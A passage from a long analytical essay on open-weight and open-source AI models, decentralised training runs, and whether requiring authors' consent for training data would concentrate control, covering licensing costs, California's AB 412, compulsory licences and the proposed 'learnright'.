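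| Alter it | Only as the developer allows | Yes, by training it further | Yes, and by changing how training starts |
| Inspect it | No | The weights, but not what they came from | The weights, the code and an account of the data |
| Rebuild it | No | No | Roughly, with enough money and similar data |

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi as open-weight, and OLMo, Pythia and Marin as open-source. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia publishes much but not all of their data. Someone can make pictures at home with an open-weight image generator without knowing whether it was trained on a particular illustrator's drawings. The illustrator doesn't know either, and has a chance of finding out only if the developer also describes the data.

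### The dispute over data

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and training the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". That information includes where all the data came from and how the developer chose and filtered it.

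The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* doesn't require developers to release all their training data. They must publish whatever they may lawfully pass on, and say where to find material that others can view or buy. For data that nobody may share, such as medical records, they need only give a description detailed enough for another hospital to assemble a similar set from its own patients. The organisation argues that laws often let people train on a work but not redistribute it, so a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It also argues that training data isn't equivalent to source code, because people who modify a finished model don't necessarily use the original data.

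Schneier on Security's *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* argues that training data is a neural network's source code, because it is how the network gets its program. In 2025 Mo Zhou proposed that Debian treat models released without their training data as failing its free-software guidelines, but later withdrew the proposal. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objects that the public can't reproduce systems that meet the definition. He also asks where the painters, novelists and musicians were when programmers drafted it. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) is sympathetic to the definition but calls its data rules contentious.

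Whether someone needs the original training data to modify a model depends on the modification. They can teach a finished model Welsh with new examples alone. But removing one illustrator's influence means retraining the model without her drawings, which requires the original data or something very like it.

Neither side's rule requires consent. Pythia, one of the models that passed the Open Source Initiative's trial of its definition, was trained on the Pile, a public collection that included the pirated books in Books3. Publishing the Pile helped provenance by making the piracy much easier to discover, but it also gave a copy of the books to everyone who downloaded the collection. If every developer had to publish all its training data, authors whose work was used without permission would have it copied without permission again.

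### What dependence remains

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in "Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters" (2024) that openness doesn't by itself spread power. They accept that it can make systems easier to examine, reuse and extend. But building a large model still takes computing power that few companies own and data that is expensive to prepare, often with poorly paid labour. Aalborg University's summary of an earlier version adds a third obstacle, that companies have taken over the word "open" and use it more for marketing than description. Openness can even strengthen large companies. Meta released PyTorch and Google released TensorFlow, the main software for building models, and outsiders who learn and improve these tools do useful work for both companies.

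How much this matters depends partly on how good open models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as a given open model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

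Other measures give similar or larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare models for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure may better reflect users' experience. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached these scores sooner with unreleased models.

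Someone with the machines to run it can use an open model nearly as capable as the best closed one. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model trailed the leader by three points on another Artificial Analysis index, while the best model that fits on a single graphics chip trailed by 23. The blind man who needs a chatbot to read his letters could therefore stop depending on a developer's decisions, but a model on his own computer would be much weaker. He might instead rent a stronger one from any of several hosts.

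Widder, Whittaker and West are right about the next model, though. A user who holds a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro still depends on Moonshot or some other rich developer for its successor. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, had open weights in August 2026, and that Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. Any of these developers could stop publishing weights. Openness limits what a developer can do with a model it has already released, but gives users no say in whether it releases another.

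### Training one model on many people's machines

Users would have more say if they could train models together, but the obstacle is communication between chips. During training, each chip calculates from its own batch of text how the model's weights should change. If the chips didn't share these changes, their copies of the model would diverge. In a data centre, chips synchronise several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. *Decentralized Training Looms*, by Pluralis, a company that builds decentralised training systems, says that internet connections carry 100 to 1,000 times less data than the links inside a data centre.

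Engineers have reduced the traffic by making machines synchronise less often and send less each time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined both methods to train a model with 72 billion weights. Each participant starts a round with the same weights, θ, and trains alone for 30 steps on its own share of the text. This takes 20 minutes and leaves participant *r* with slightly different weights, θᵣ. The participant then calculates a compressed update, Cᵣ:

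Cᵣ = compress(0.95 × eᵣ + θ − θᵣ)

new eᵣ = 0.95 × eᵣ + θ − θᵣ − Cᵣ

new θ = θ − α × (average of every participant's C)

To compress an update, the program keeps only the 64 largest numbers in each block of 4,096 and rounds each to one of four values. The term eᵣ stores what compression left out, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually included in an update. Subtracting the average moves the shared weights towards the weights the participants reached, and α sets how far. Every participant applies the same average, so they all start the next round with identical weights.

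An uncompressed update for 72 billion weights would fill about 288 gigabytes and take hours to upload over an ordinary connection. Compression shrinks it to about 2 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the machines spent about 94.5 percent of their time training. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet, the figure was 82 percent with a model a seventh the size.

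Strangers may also send useless or copied updates. In the Covenant run, a program called a validator checked whether updates reduced the model's errors on small samples of text. It penalised participants whose updates helped more with random text than with their assigned text, since this suggested copying. The validator accepted at most 20 updates a round, and a blockchain recorded who had earned rewards. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run.

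Covenant's organisers let anyone join, but expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. A complete server with eight costs several hundred thousand dollars. *Agora* (2026) describes a run that people with ordinary computers could join. Its system divides the model into stages and gives each machine a single stage, so no machine has to hold the whole model. About 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model called Pluralis-8B over 40 days, and could join or leave at any time. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) also has each machine train only part of a model, and used 16 separate graphics cards to train a model with two billion weights.

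The table compares these runs with two from data centres. The computing figures in the first three rows come from a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per active weight per token of text.

| Model | Weights | Tokens of training text | Operations | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 0.03 × 10²⁴ | 330 machines, mostly consumer |
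| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.06 × 10²⁴ | Up to 14 approved sites |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | At least 70 participants |
| Marin 535B (2026) | 535 billion, 23 billion active at once | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | One donated cluster |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 38 × 10²⁴ | Meta's |

Covenant-72B was the largest run of its kind when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026, but Meta had used about 80 times as much computing for a Llama model two years earlier. Its settings imply about 260,000 chip-hours of accepted work, which would cost roughly $1 million at a rental price of $4 an hour. A leading system costs hundreds of millions. On standard tests, Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1 percent on a broad test of knowledge, where Llama 2 scored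 65.6, and 80.6 percent on a test of completing everyday descriptions, where Llama 2 scored 84.3. Covenant-72B had learned from little more than half as much text, so training over the internet seems to reduce quality only slightly, but it lacks scale.

### Shared machines and shared decisions

A single company can train a model across many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates communities that train over the internet from large companies that split one run between their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run of the second kind, spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart to find enough electricity. In Buterin's terms, that run would be architecturally decentralised but still politically centralised.

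Even Covenant's participants did not control the model the way Codeberg's members control its AI policy. The organisers chose the design, the text and the training schedule, and the validator determined whose work counted. The updates passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. But the organisers published the weights under a free licence, so anyone who disliked their choices could develop the model further without them.

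*Agora*'s design gives no single party the full weights, so no company can seize the model. This also makes leaving harder than with free software, because a dissatisfied user cannot take a copy of the model. The model keeps working only while enough of the other owners stay connected.

Models can also be trained on public computers. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model with about a trillion weights on shared European facilities. Mozilla mentions a Swiss consortium that used public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Public ownership still centralises control, though voters can hold the owner to account.

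Marin, a project that began at Stanford, goes furthest in openness. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) says the team documents the whole run in public as it happens, including the data and the predicted results. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) adds that the team publishes its failed experiments. Yet Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the computing to a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's head, Jen-Hsun Huang, and his wife. Marin is a strong example of Widder, Whittaker and West's point, because it publishes all its work but still needs a chip company's founder to pay for the chips.

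Sharing the computing does not change whose work a model learns from. Covenant-72B was trained mainly on web text from a collection built from Common Crawl, whose makers did not ask the writers for permission. In *federated learning*, another form of joint training, each participant trains the model on data that never leaves their own device and sends back only changes to the model. *Towards Community-Driven Generative AI* proposes building generative models this way, so that people contribute private material by choice. An illustrator who joined such a project would know what she was contributing and could stop at any time, although the model would keep what it had already learned. This is still a proposal, and the largest training runs over the internet have taken their text from the web, as other developers do.

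### How AI Horde works

Running a finished model is much easier to share among computers than training one, because a single machine can handle each request without synchronising with the others. AI Horde has worked this way since 2022. A user sends a request from any compatible program to the Horde's server, which queues it. A volunteer's computer that has the right model then collects the request, generates the picture or text and returns it. Volunteers earn points called kudos, which move their own requests up the queue. People without a graphics card or even an account can use the service free if they are willing to wait.

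AI Horde is less decentralised than BitTorrent because one server runs its queue. But its code is free software, so a group that disagreed with the operator could start another Horde. Privacy is a more practical drawback, since a volunteer with altered software could read the requests they receive. The volunteers mostly run models that companies trained, including versions of Stable Diffusion, so they have no say in the training data.

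### The "give it back" argument

The doctoral student on Lemmy would accept a model trained on the whole of Anna's Archive if its maker released everything. Hong likewise objects to enclosure rather than training.

1. Developers made generative models from work that a great many people published.
2. Whoever makes something from everyone's work owes everyone access to it.
3. A closed model withholds that access.
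4. So developers should open their models.

Premise 1 is true of most large models, though "everyone" is an exaggeration, and the developer's engineers and chips contributed too. Premise 3 is also fair, since the owner of a free chatbot can withdraw access at any time.

Premise 2 is too strong as stated. A lexicographer may read millions of published sentences to write a dictionary, and hardly anyone thinks she must give it away. But a closed model, unlike her dictionary, may reduce the kind of public writing it was trained on. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* found that activity on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow fell by 25 percent in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable forums that ChatGPT should have affected less. Questions that people once asked where anyone could read the answers moved into private conversations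 whose records belong to OpenAI. According to the study, this could turn an online commons into a private database.

A better version of premise 2 would therefore be that anyone who depletes a shared resource has a duty to help restore it. That supports opening the models, but publishing their weights isn't enough to meet the duty, because it won't bring anyone back to the forum.

So far the argument is about sharing benefits fairly. To answer the complaint about consent, it must also show that once a model is open, the people whose work went into it have nothing left to complain about. Suppose the illustrator put a clear notice on her site in 2023 forbidding AI training, and a developer trained on her drawings anyway and then published the weights. She can now run the generator for free, but so can all her clients, and if she refused because she feared the competition, publication has made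 things worse for her. She has received a benefit she didn't ask for, and the developer has still ignored her refusal.

Others refuse because they don't want everyone to have what they made. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. A developer who scraped those recordings and released a model publicly would override the condition on which people agreed to speak.

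Defenders of the extra step face a dilemma. If authors have no right to refuse training, as Shoemaker's view implies, then the illustrator had no complaint about consent for openness to resolve. If they do have that right, giving the product away doesn't excuse violating it, just as free prints don't entitle a photographer to ignore a sitter's refusal. Defenders can avoid the dilemma if the author's claim is real but a large enough public benefit can outweigh it, which is close to how Solove and Hartzog would judge scraping of personal data. Openness would then count in the developer's favour, because more people would gain and no company could keep the gains for itself, but it still wouldn't count as the illustrator's permission.

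Free Software Magazine's *Corporations trained AI on everything they could, so why can't we?* argues that large companies trained on copyrighted work, grew dominant, and now benefit from rules that newcomers have to obey. It proposes that communities train openly on a similar scale, using "training hives" of donated computers and keeping signed records of where the data came from. The complaint about unequal enforcement is a good one, but courts could also end the inequality by holding the large companies to the same rules. If an author has already refused to let her book be used for training, a community that trains on it ignores her refusal just as a company would. The article partly acknowledges this, since its hives would use "approved" data and its ideal archive would state the rights in every book.

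### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing weights also makes a later refusal largely ineffective. If the illustrator persuades the developer of a closed model that it shouldn't have used her drawings, the developer can block requests that name her, leave her work out of the next version and retire the old one. Once the weights are published, the developer can take these steps only with its own copies, not with those other people have downloaded.

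Greg Rutkowski's case shows the difference that open weights make. Stability AI could stop his name from working in a new version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, but people who had downloaded the older version kept it. In July 2023 the news site Decrypt reported that users had also made an add-on that restored his style to the newer version. No company's agreement could have prevented this, and he had no way of finding everyone who had a copy.

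Researchers value the same permanence. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* recommends considering open-weight models because other scientists can, in principle, retrieve one years later and rerun an analysis, whereas a closed model may have disappeared. Rutkowski wants the old version gone, but a developer that has published the weights cannot withdraw them.

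The loss to authors is limited, because closed developers can withdraw a model but are rarely obliged to. An artist whom the developer ignores is no better off with a closed model than with an open one, at least until the developer replaces the model for other reasons. But regulators or courts could order a closed developer to act on refusals, whereas no order can recall downloaded copies of an open model. The difference is greatest for personal data. If a model has memorised the neighbour's name and street from the caption to his portrait, the developer of a closed model can filter them out of its answers, but anyone with the weights of an open model can run it without the filter.

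A developer that planned to publish its weights could reduce the problem by listing its sources before training and giving people time to object. Asking at that stage would matter more because it would be their only effective chance to object.

### Openness as a condition of consent

*The Web Scraping Consent Model Was Always Broken*, a blog post, suggests letting authors permit training on condition that the resulting model is open. At a minimum, the developer would have to publish the weights and training data. The writer would also like some guarantee that people will license the model's outputs openly. Hong's proposed licence includes a similar condition. This differs from the "give it back" argument because the author sets the condition in advance. The illustrator could accept it, ask for payment instead or refuse altogether, and the writer considers all three reasonable.

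The condition works like copyleft, but its legal basis is less secure. A copyleft licence can set terms because people need permission to distribute someone else's program. If the law lets developers train without permission, as American courts may decide under fair use, they can ignore the licence. In Europe, an author can reserve her rights in machine-readable form and then offer commercial developers a licence on her own terms.

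Besides relying on the law, the post proposes a hosting platform where people prove once, anonymously, that they are human and then browse freely, while crawlers must ask for access and perhaps pay for each page. No barrier will stop scraping without consent completely, so the aim is to make it too expensive to be worthwhile. The platform would give individual authors some of the protection that developers already give their chatbots through accounts and terms of use, without authors having to build it themselves.

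The demand for open training data can conflict with the terms artists set. A developer can publish the illustrator's drawings if she has agreed, but not those of an artist who allowed training and forbade redistribution. To meet her condition, a model could train only on work whose creators allow it to be passed on. Otherwise she would have to accept a description of the remaining data, as the Open Source Initiative does. The guarantee about outputs may be even harder to secure, because open licences depend on copyright, which machine-made work does not have in the United States.

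Consent on these terms is permanent. The illustrator could stop licensing her drawings for new models, but the condition she set would have made the old one impossible to recall. Anyone asking fairly for her consent would have to tell her this before she answered.

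## Whether requiring permission would concentrate control

Many critics of generative AI want developers to ask permission before training on people's work, and also want to reduce the power of a handful of companies. These aims may conflict, because if every work needs a licence, perhaps only the richest companies can afford to train a model. Requiring consent would then make control more centralised.

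Investors in AI make this argument, and they would profit if lawmakers accepted it. In his essay on the "freedom to learn", Perault warns that expensive licences and complicated terms of access would shut out start-ups, which he calls "Little Tech", and that weaker competition would raise prices and make products worse. His employer, a16z (2023), told the US Copyright Office that it backs start-ups that build or rely on AI. Such companies are worth more if their training material is free. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, and Carys Craig, a Canadian copyright scholar, are not AI investors and make much the same argument.

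### The entry-barrier argument

1. A capable general model learns from the work of millions of people, most of whom have no contract with its developer.
2. If training needs permission, the developer must find the owners, negotiate with them and pay them.
3. This costs a small developer about as much as a large one.
4. Large developers can afford it, and some already hold huge stores of their own users' material.
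5. So a permission rule would leave fewer developers, and they would be the richest ones.
6. So people who object to centralised control have a reason not to demand consent.

Finding the owners is expensive. In *The AI Copyright Trap*, Craig argues that tracing the owners of billions of works is practically impossible, as anyone who has tried to do it for a single work knows. She suspects that some people demand it to slow the technology down. The administrator of Anthropic's settlement with authors expected to spend about $31 on each listed book. At that rate, dealing with the owners of five billion pictures would cost $155 billion.

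Permission is easier to get for published books. Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible*, defends licensing for publishers' works, whose owners a developer can usually identify. A developer could also save money by buying licences in bulk from picture agencies and websites. But if a portfolio site's terms let it license an illustrator's drawings, it can do so without asking her, so the cheapest permission may not come from the illustrator.

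Owners can also refuse to license their work. Ross Intelligence asked to license Westlaw's material before it bought its contractor's memos, and Westlaw refused, according to *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a state bill. More money might not have helped Ross, because it was asking the company it hoped to replace. Large developers have had trouble too. Meta tried to license books from several publishers, found it harder than expected and turned to shadow libraries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog". These two examples show that licensing is slow, not that it is impossible, and both companies could have paid for it.

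Under a permission rule, companies that already hold data would need fewer licences than their rivals. Google and Meta can train on much of what their users post, under terms those users have accepted. The rule would make this data more valuable, because rivals could no longer collect similar material for free.

### What licences cost

Press reports have put prices on a few large deals.

| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Who receives the money |
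|---|---|---|
| News Corp to OpenAI (2024) | More than $250 million over five years, partly as credit for OpenAI's services | The publisher |
| Reddit to Google (2024) | About $60 million a year | Reddit, not the people who wrote the posts |
| HarperCollins to Microsoft (2024) | $5,000 a book for three years | The author and the publisher, half each |
| *The New York Times* to Amazon (2025) | $20 million to $25 million a year | The publisher |

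Some of these deals also let the buyer show articles in a chatbot's answers, so the prices overstate what training rights alone would cost. Only HarperCollins asked its authors individually whether they wanted to take part.

The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing Isn’t the Enemy of AI Innovation, It’s the Backbone* reports that AI companies "large and small" are signing licences, but all the buyers in the table are large. Small developers may be unable to afford such deals, or may see no reason to pay while they can use the open web for free.

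Google's payment to Reddit of $60 million a year is trivial for the company, at about 0.03 percent of the $205 billion that its parent may spend on buildings and equipment this year. But it is nearly as much as OpenAI spent on computing for GPT-4, which an estimate cited by the California Senate Judiciary Committee puts at $63 million. A developer with only enough money for one such model would have to nearly double its budget to license Reddit's data for a year.

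*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to produce the training text of 64 language models. For every model, this is at least ten times the cost of the training run. For GPT-4 it is 300 times, and for DeepSeek-V3 6,000 times. Licences could cost much less because many developers could share the cost of the text, just as a novel that took years to write can sell for a few dollars because many readers share the cost. Still, the ratios suggest that licences become a bigger obstacle as computing gets cheaper, since DeepSeek-V3's ratio is so high partly because its training run cost so little.

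Suppose a large developer spends $500 million on computing for one model, and a small developer spends $1 million, roughly what it would have cost to rent the computing for Covenant-72B. Both want the same 10,000 recent books. The price per book below is HarperCollins's, and the other figures are assumptions.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $500 million | $1 million |
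| Licences at $5,000 a book | $50 million | $50 million |
| Licences as a share of the total | 9% | 98% |
| Licences at a tenth of the computing bill | $50 million | $100,000 |
| Licences as a share of the total | 9% | 9% |

If the authors charged a fixed price per book, the small developer would give up and they would collect $50 million from the large one. If they charged a tenth of each developer's computing bill, they would collect $50.1 million and both developers would survive. Whether a permission rule concentrates control therefore depends heavily on how owners charge. Owners have some reason to give small developers a discount, because a low fee is better than none. But a small deal takes almost as much negotiating as a large one, and an owner in Westlaw's position may prefer to have no new rival.

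The example covers only a small part of a model's training text. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 8.5 million books of 130,000 tokens each. Licensing that much text at HarperCollins's price would cost $42 billion. Nobody would pay that much for ordinary web pages, so most training text would have to be far cheaper than a recent book, or free.

### Authors as unpaid suppliers

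Authors and publishers reply that developers pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and that nobody proposes Nvidia should give away chips so that start-ups can compete with Google. In 2018 the publisher Brush Education told a Canadian parliamentary committee that there was no "justification for turning authors and publishers into unpaid suppliers to technology developers". It complained that an industry with thin margins would be subsidising one that could easily afford to pay. If the public wants more small developers, it can fund them from taxes.

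Supporters of requiring permission can also argue that the cost of computing, not licensing, keeps small companies out. For years developers trained on whatever they could copy, and the industry became concentrated anyway, because free training data does not help a company that cannot afford the chips.

This reply is good for the leading models but weaker for small ones. The participants in Covenant-72B got round the cost of computing by pooling their machines, and Marin did so with a donation. Licences at a fixed price would have stopped both projects. Any number of developers can also train on the same novel, whereas two companies can't use the same chip at once. Free training therefore costs a novelist less than free chips would cost Nvidia, though someone still has to pay for the novel to be written.

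A permission rule with badly set prices would do the most harm to small and open projects, which critics of centralised control tend to favour, and would barely affect the largest companies.

### California's AB 412

AB 412, the bill that the committee analysed, would have set a milder rule, requiring neither permission nor payment. Under the June 2026 version, an artist could send a developer the registration numbers of her works. The developer then had 30 days to search its training data, including for cropped and resized copies, and tell her which of the works it had used. Each further day of delay counted as a separate violation, for which she could claim at least $1,000, so a developer that answered a year late could have owed $365,000 or more. The bill's author later agreed to give developers 30 days' notice to correct a violation before anyone could sue.

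Artists and actors sponsored California's A.B. 412 because artists now usually have to sue to find out whether a developer used a particular work. EFF opposed the bill, warning in a post reprinted as Techdirt's *California’s A.B. 412* (2025) that only a few companies own large libraries or can afford to license enough material to build a model. In a letter to the state Senate about the draft of 28 May, EFF (2026) argued that developers could not comply because the Copyright Office registers many photographs in groups and has no searchable list that matches works to owners, and because an owner may register a picture after a developer has checked. EFF added in a blog post that large companies would hire lawyers and compliance teams, while many independent developers would not even try.

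The June version of the bill addressed much of this. The artist supplied the registration number, so the developer did not have to search the register. The bill exempted models trained only on work licensed for that purpose, as well as models trained only on datasets that anyone can download for free, which would have protected open projects that publish their data. But the artist did not have to send a copy good enough to train on, so a developer might still have had to look for a drawing with little more than a registration number and a thumbnail.

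Small companies can disclose much about where their data came from, as AI21 Labs and Writer have, although AB 412 called for information about individual works. Opponents of concentration also disagreed about the bill. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, welcomed it as a check on Big Tech and complained only that it left artists to do the investigating.

Craig doubts that such disclosure is worth the trouble. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has compared developers who say their datasets are too big to document with a restaurant that can't say what is in its food. Craig answers that ingredient lists protect diners rather than suppliers. That is true of restaurants, but people who suspect that a developer took their work without permission also have a good reason to see what is in a dataset.

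AB 412 passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 16 and cleared two Senate committees. A third, which deals with spending, held it back on 13 August 2026 (LegiScan, *CA AB412*). The session ended on 31 August (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026), so the bill died without a vote in the full Senate.

### Payment without a veto

American lawmakers faced a similar conflict over player pianos. In the early 1900s the Aeolian Company, a leading maker of piano rolls, signed exclusive agreements with many music publishers, expecting composers to gain a right over rolls. Congress created that right in 1909. To prevent a monopoly, it also let anyone who paid two cents a copy record a song once the owner had allowed one recording. Under such a compulsory licence, the composer is paid but cannot refuse permission.

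A compulsory licence for AI would let any developer train on published work at an official rate. Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia propose a right to payment along these lines in "The Forgotten Creator" (2024). A levy is simpler still because it charges for the technology, not for each work. Canada has one on blank audio media. Martin Senftleben's "Generative AI and Author Remuneration" (2023) suggests a levy on generative AI to finance social and cultural funds for authors. If the levy were a share of revenue, a hobbyist who gave a model away would owe nothing.

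Both schemes keep training open to newcomers, but neither restores consent. The Authors Guild (2025) objects that unlicensed training takes away authors' right to decide who uses their work and how. If the illustrator refused because she did not want a machine competing with her, payment does not resolve her objection. Pasquale and Sun (2024) would combine payment with a right to opt out.

Any payment might also be tiny. The International Center for Law & Economics expects the value of any one work to a model to be extremely small. If a fund of $1 billion a year were divided equally among five billion pictures, the illustrator would get $10 a year for her fifty drawings. Craig predicts that publishers, record companies and collecting societies would keep much of the money, as they have kept much of the gain from earlier extensions of copyright. She expects copyright to become "a tool to advance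 corporate power", as quoted in York University's *AI and copyright law*. She would use competition law against powerful companies, taxes against inequality, and labour law and arts funding to help artists.

Anthropic's settlement supports Craig's prediction only in part. Publishers take half of many awards, but $1,500 for a book is not a micro-payment. The payment could be that large because the settlement covered fewer than half a million works and resolved a piracy claim.

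### A separate right over training

The proposed "learnright" would keep the author's veto. *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright.'* (Malone and Pasquale, 2026) proposes adding a right over AI training to the six exclusive rights in American copyright law. Authors would license it through brokers or a clearing house, as songwriters license performances through ASCAP, an American collecting society. Auditors would check what developers trained on, without trying to trace how that material influenced outputs, and employees who reported unlicensed training would earn rewards. In *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?*, RightsTech sees the attraction of a licensing market that could operate without first deciding whether training is fair use.

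Malone and Pasquale also argue that developers would benefit, because unpaid authors will write less and leave future models with less to learn from. They expect start-ups to pay proportionally less than Google or OpenAI. But they leave prices to supply and demand, and an exclusive right doesn't require its owner to offer a discount or deal with a rival. ASCAP has less freedom than their comparison suggests, because an antitrust settlement dating from 1941 requires it to license anyone who asks and has a judge set the fee if the two sides can't agree. A learnright with the same safeguard would admit newcomers, but authors who licensed through the clearing house could no longer refuse a particular developer.

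The learnright also protects consent less than it appears to. Eastwood, in *How ‘learnrights’ would compensate creators for AI model training*, describes it as an opt-in programme, but it is the author who must opt in, by registering her work, and developers could go on using unregistered work for free. An illustrator who had never heard of the register would be no better off than under an opt-out rule.

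| Remedy | Can the author refuse? | Who can still train? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual licences | Yes, if she still holds the rights | Mainly rich developers and those with their own data |
| Learnright | Yes, if she registers | Depends on prices and on whether owners must deal with everyone |
| Opt-out with payment | Yes, if she knows about it | Most developers, if the fee follows revenue |
| Compulsory licence | No | Anyone who can pay the official rate |
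| Levy on revenue | No | Anyone, with the biggest sellers paying most |
| Disclosure on request | No, but she can find out | Anyone who can keep good records |

A lawmaker could also require licences only from commercial developers, which would make concentration less likely. Judge Chhabria drew a similar distinction when he ruled for Meta. He found it hard to imagine that a company could fairly use books to make billions while flooding the market for them, but he thought non-profit training for medical research might be fair even if it did some harm to that market. Exempting non-commercial developers would not satisfy people who object to any training at all, as many Bluesky users did when a researcher shared their posts for free.

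### Who gains from cheap models

Free or cheap models help people who could never have paid for a tutor or a translator. The Institute of Global Politics points out that people who run a model on their own machine also gain privacy. Some evidence suggests that less skilled people gain most. In "Generative AI at Work" (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant. With it, the workers solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced workers became both faster and better, while the best workers gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. The assistant had learned largely from the best workers' conversations, so the people who contributed most to it benefited least, a complaint illustrators could also make about image models.

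These benefits are a reason to limit an author's right to refuse, since few people think that authors should have complete control over published work, but they are a weak reason to override any one refusal. If a single work is worth almost nothing to a model, a developer can leave out the illustrator's fifty drawings without making the model noticeably worse for anyone, including the blind man who uses a chatbot to read his letters. A developer who says that the drawings are worth too little to pay for can hardly also claim that the public needs them in the model.

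If so many people refused that models became much worse, access would be a serious reason to override some refusals, but not a reason to pay nothing. A government that takes a field for a railway compensates the farmer. Similarly, the benefit to the public supports a compulsory licence better than it supports free scraping.

Craig also worries that if developers train only on what they can license, they will mostly buy from big publishers and platforms, and communities whose languages and cultures those companies neglect will get worse models. That is a reason for developers to seek out these communities and make them an offer, but the Māori speech project's restrictive licence shows that these communities may not want to be included.

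### Websites that close themselves off

Authors who cannot legally stop AI training on their work can still shut people out of their websites. White's March 2025 essay *Wait, not like that* describes artists who have given up their online galleries, and sites that now demand payment, registration or proof that the visitor is human. These barriers keep out readers who cannot pay, disabled people who struggle with the tests, and anyone who would have found the page through a search engine. Perault mentions a report that *The New York Times* is removing its articles from digital libraries such as the Internet Archive, which historians use.

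Restricting access to a site can also help a dominant company. In July 2024 the news site 404 Media found that new Reddit posts no longer appeared in Bing and several other search engines, while Google could still show them. Reddit denied that its deal with Google was the reason, and said it had blocked companies that would not make promises about how they would use Reddit's material for AI.

Scraping is expensive even for sites that want to stay open. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the total bandwidth used to download its pictures and videos had grown 50 percent since January 2024. Automated programs accounted for about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic.

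White thinks that keeping this material open matters more than keeping AI companies away from it. White sees no loss if a Wikipedia editor's work makes it possible for a child to learn from ChatGPT that carbon dioxide traps heat. The danger is that AI companies will exhaust the projects they depend on, by raising the projects' costs and giving readers no reason to visit, edit or donate, until a few companies control access to what volunteers wrote. Stricter licences would not help much, in White's view, because developers already train on work whose owners have reserved every right. A licence also cannot rule out every use an author dislikes and still leave the work free for everyone else.

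This argument is persuasive for people who published to give their work away, but less so for the illustrator, who posted her drawings to win commissions. White's evidence can also support stronger rights of refusal. People put their work behind walls because nobody has to obey a notice refusing scraping. If the law made developers respect a refusal, the illustrator could leave her gallery open to human visitors, so a permission rule might keep more of the web open than allowing scraping without permission does.

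White prefers contracts and collective bargaining to broader copyright, and cites Wikimedia Enterprise as a model. It sells AI companies a fast feed of Wikipedia's contents, and the fees pay for the load those companies create. Anyone can still read the site or download its text for free, so students and start-ups keep their access. Wikipedia's editors get no veto, but they agreed to reuse when they chose a free licence. That licence requires credit, which White says most AI companies still do not give.

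## Cases that separate the three factors

Most arguments about generative AI concern chatbots and image generators that have all three disputed features, so it is hard to tell which feature people object to. Comparing models that differ in only one feature makes this easier. If two models are equally open and have equally well-disclosed data, but a critic accepts only one of them, consent probably explains the difference.

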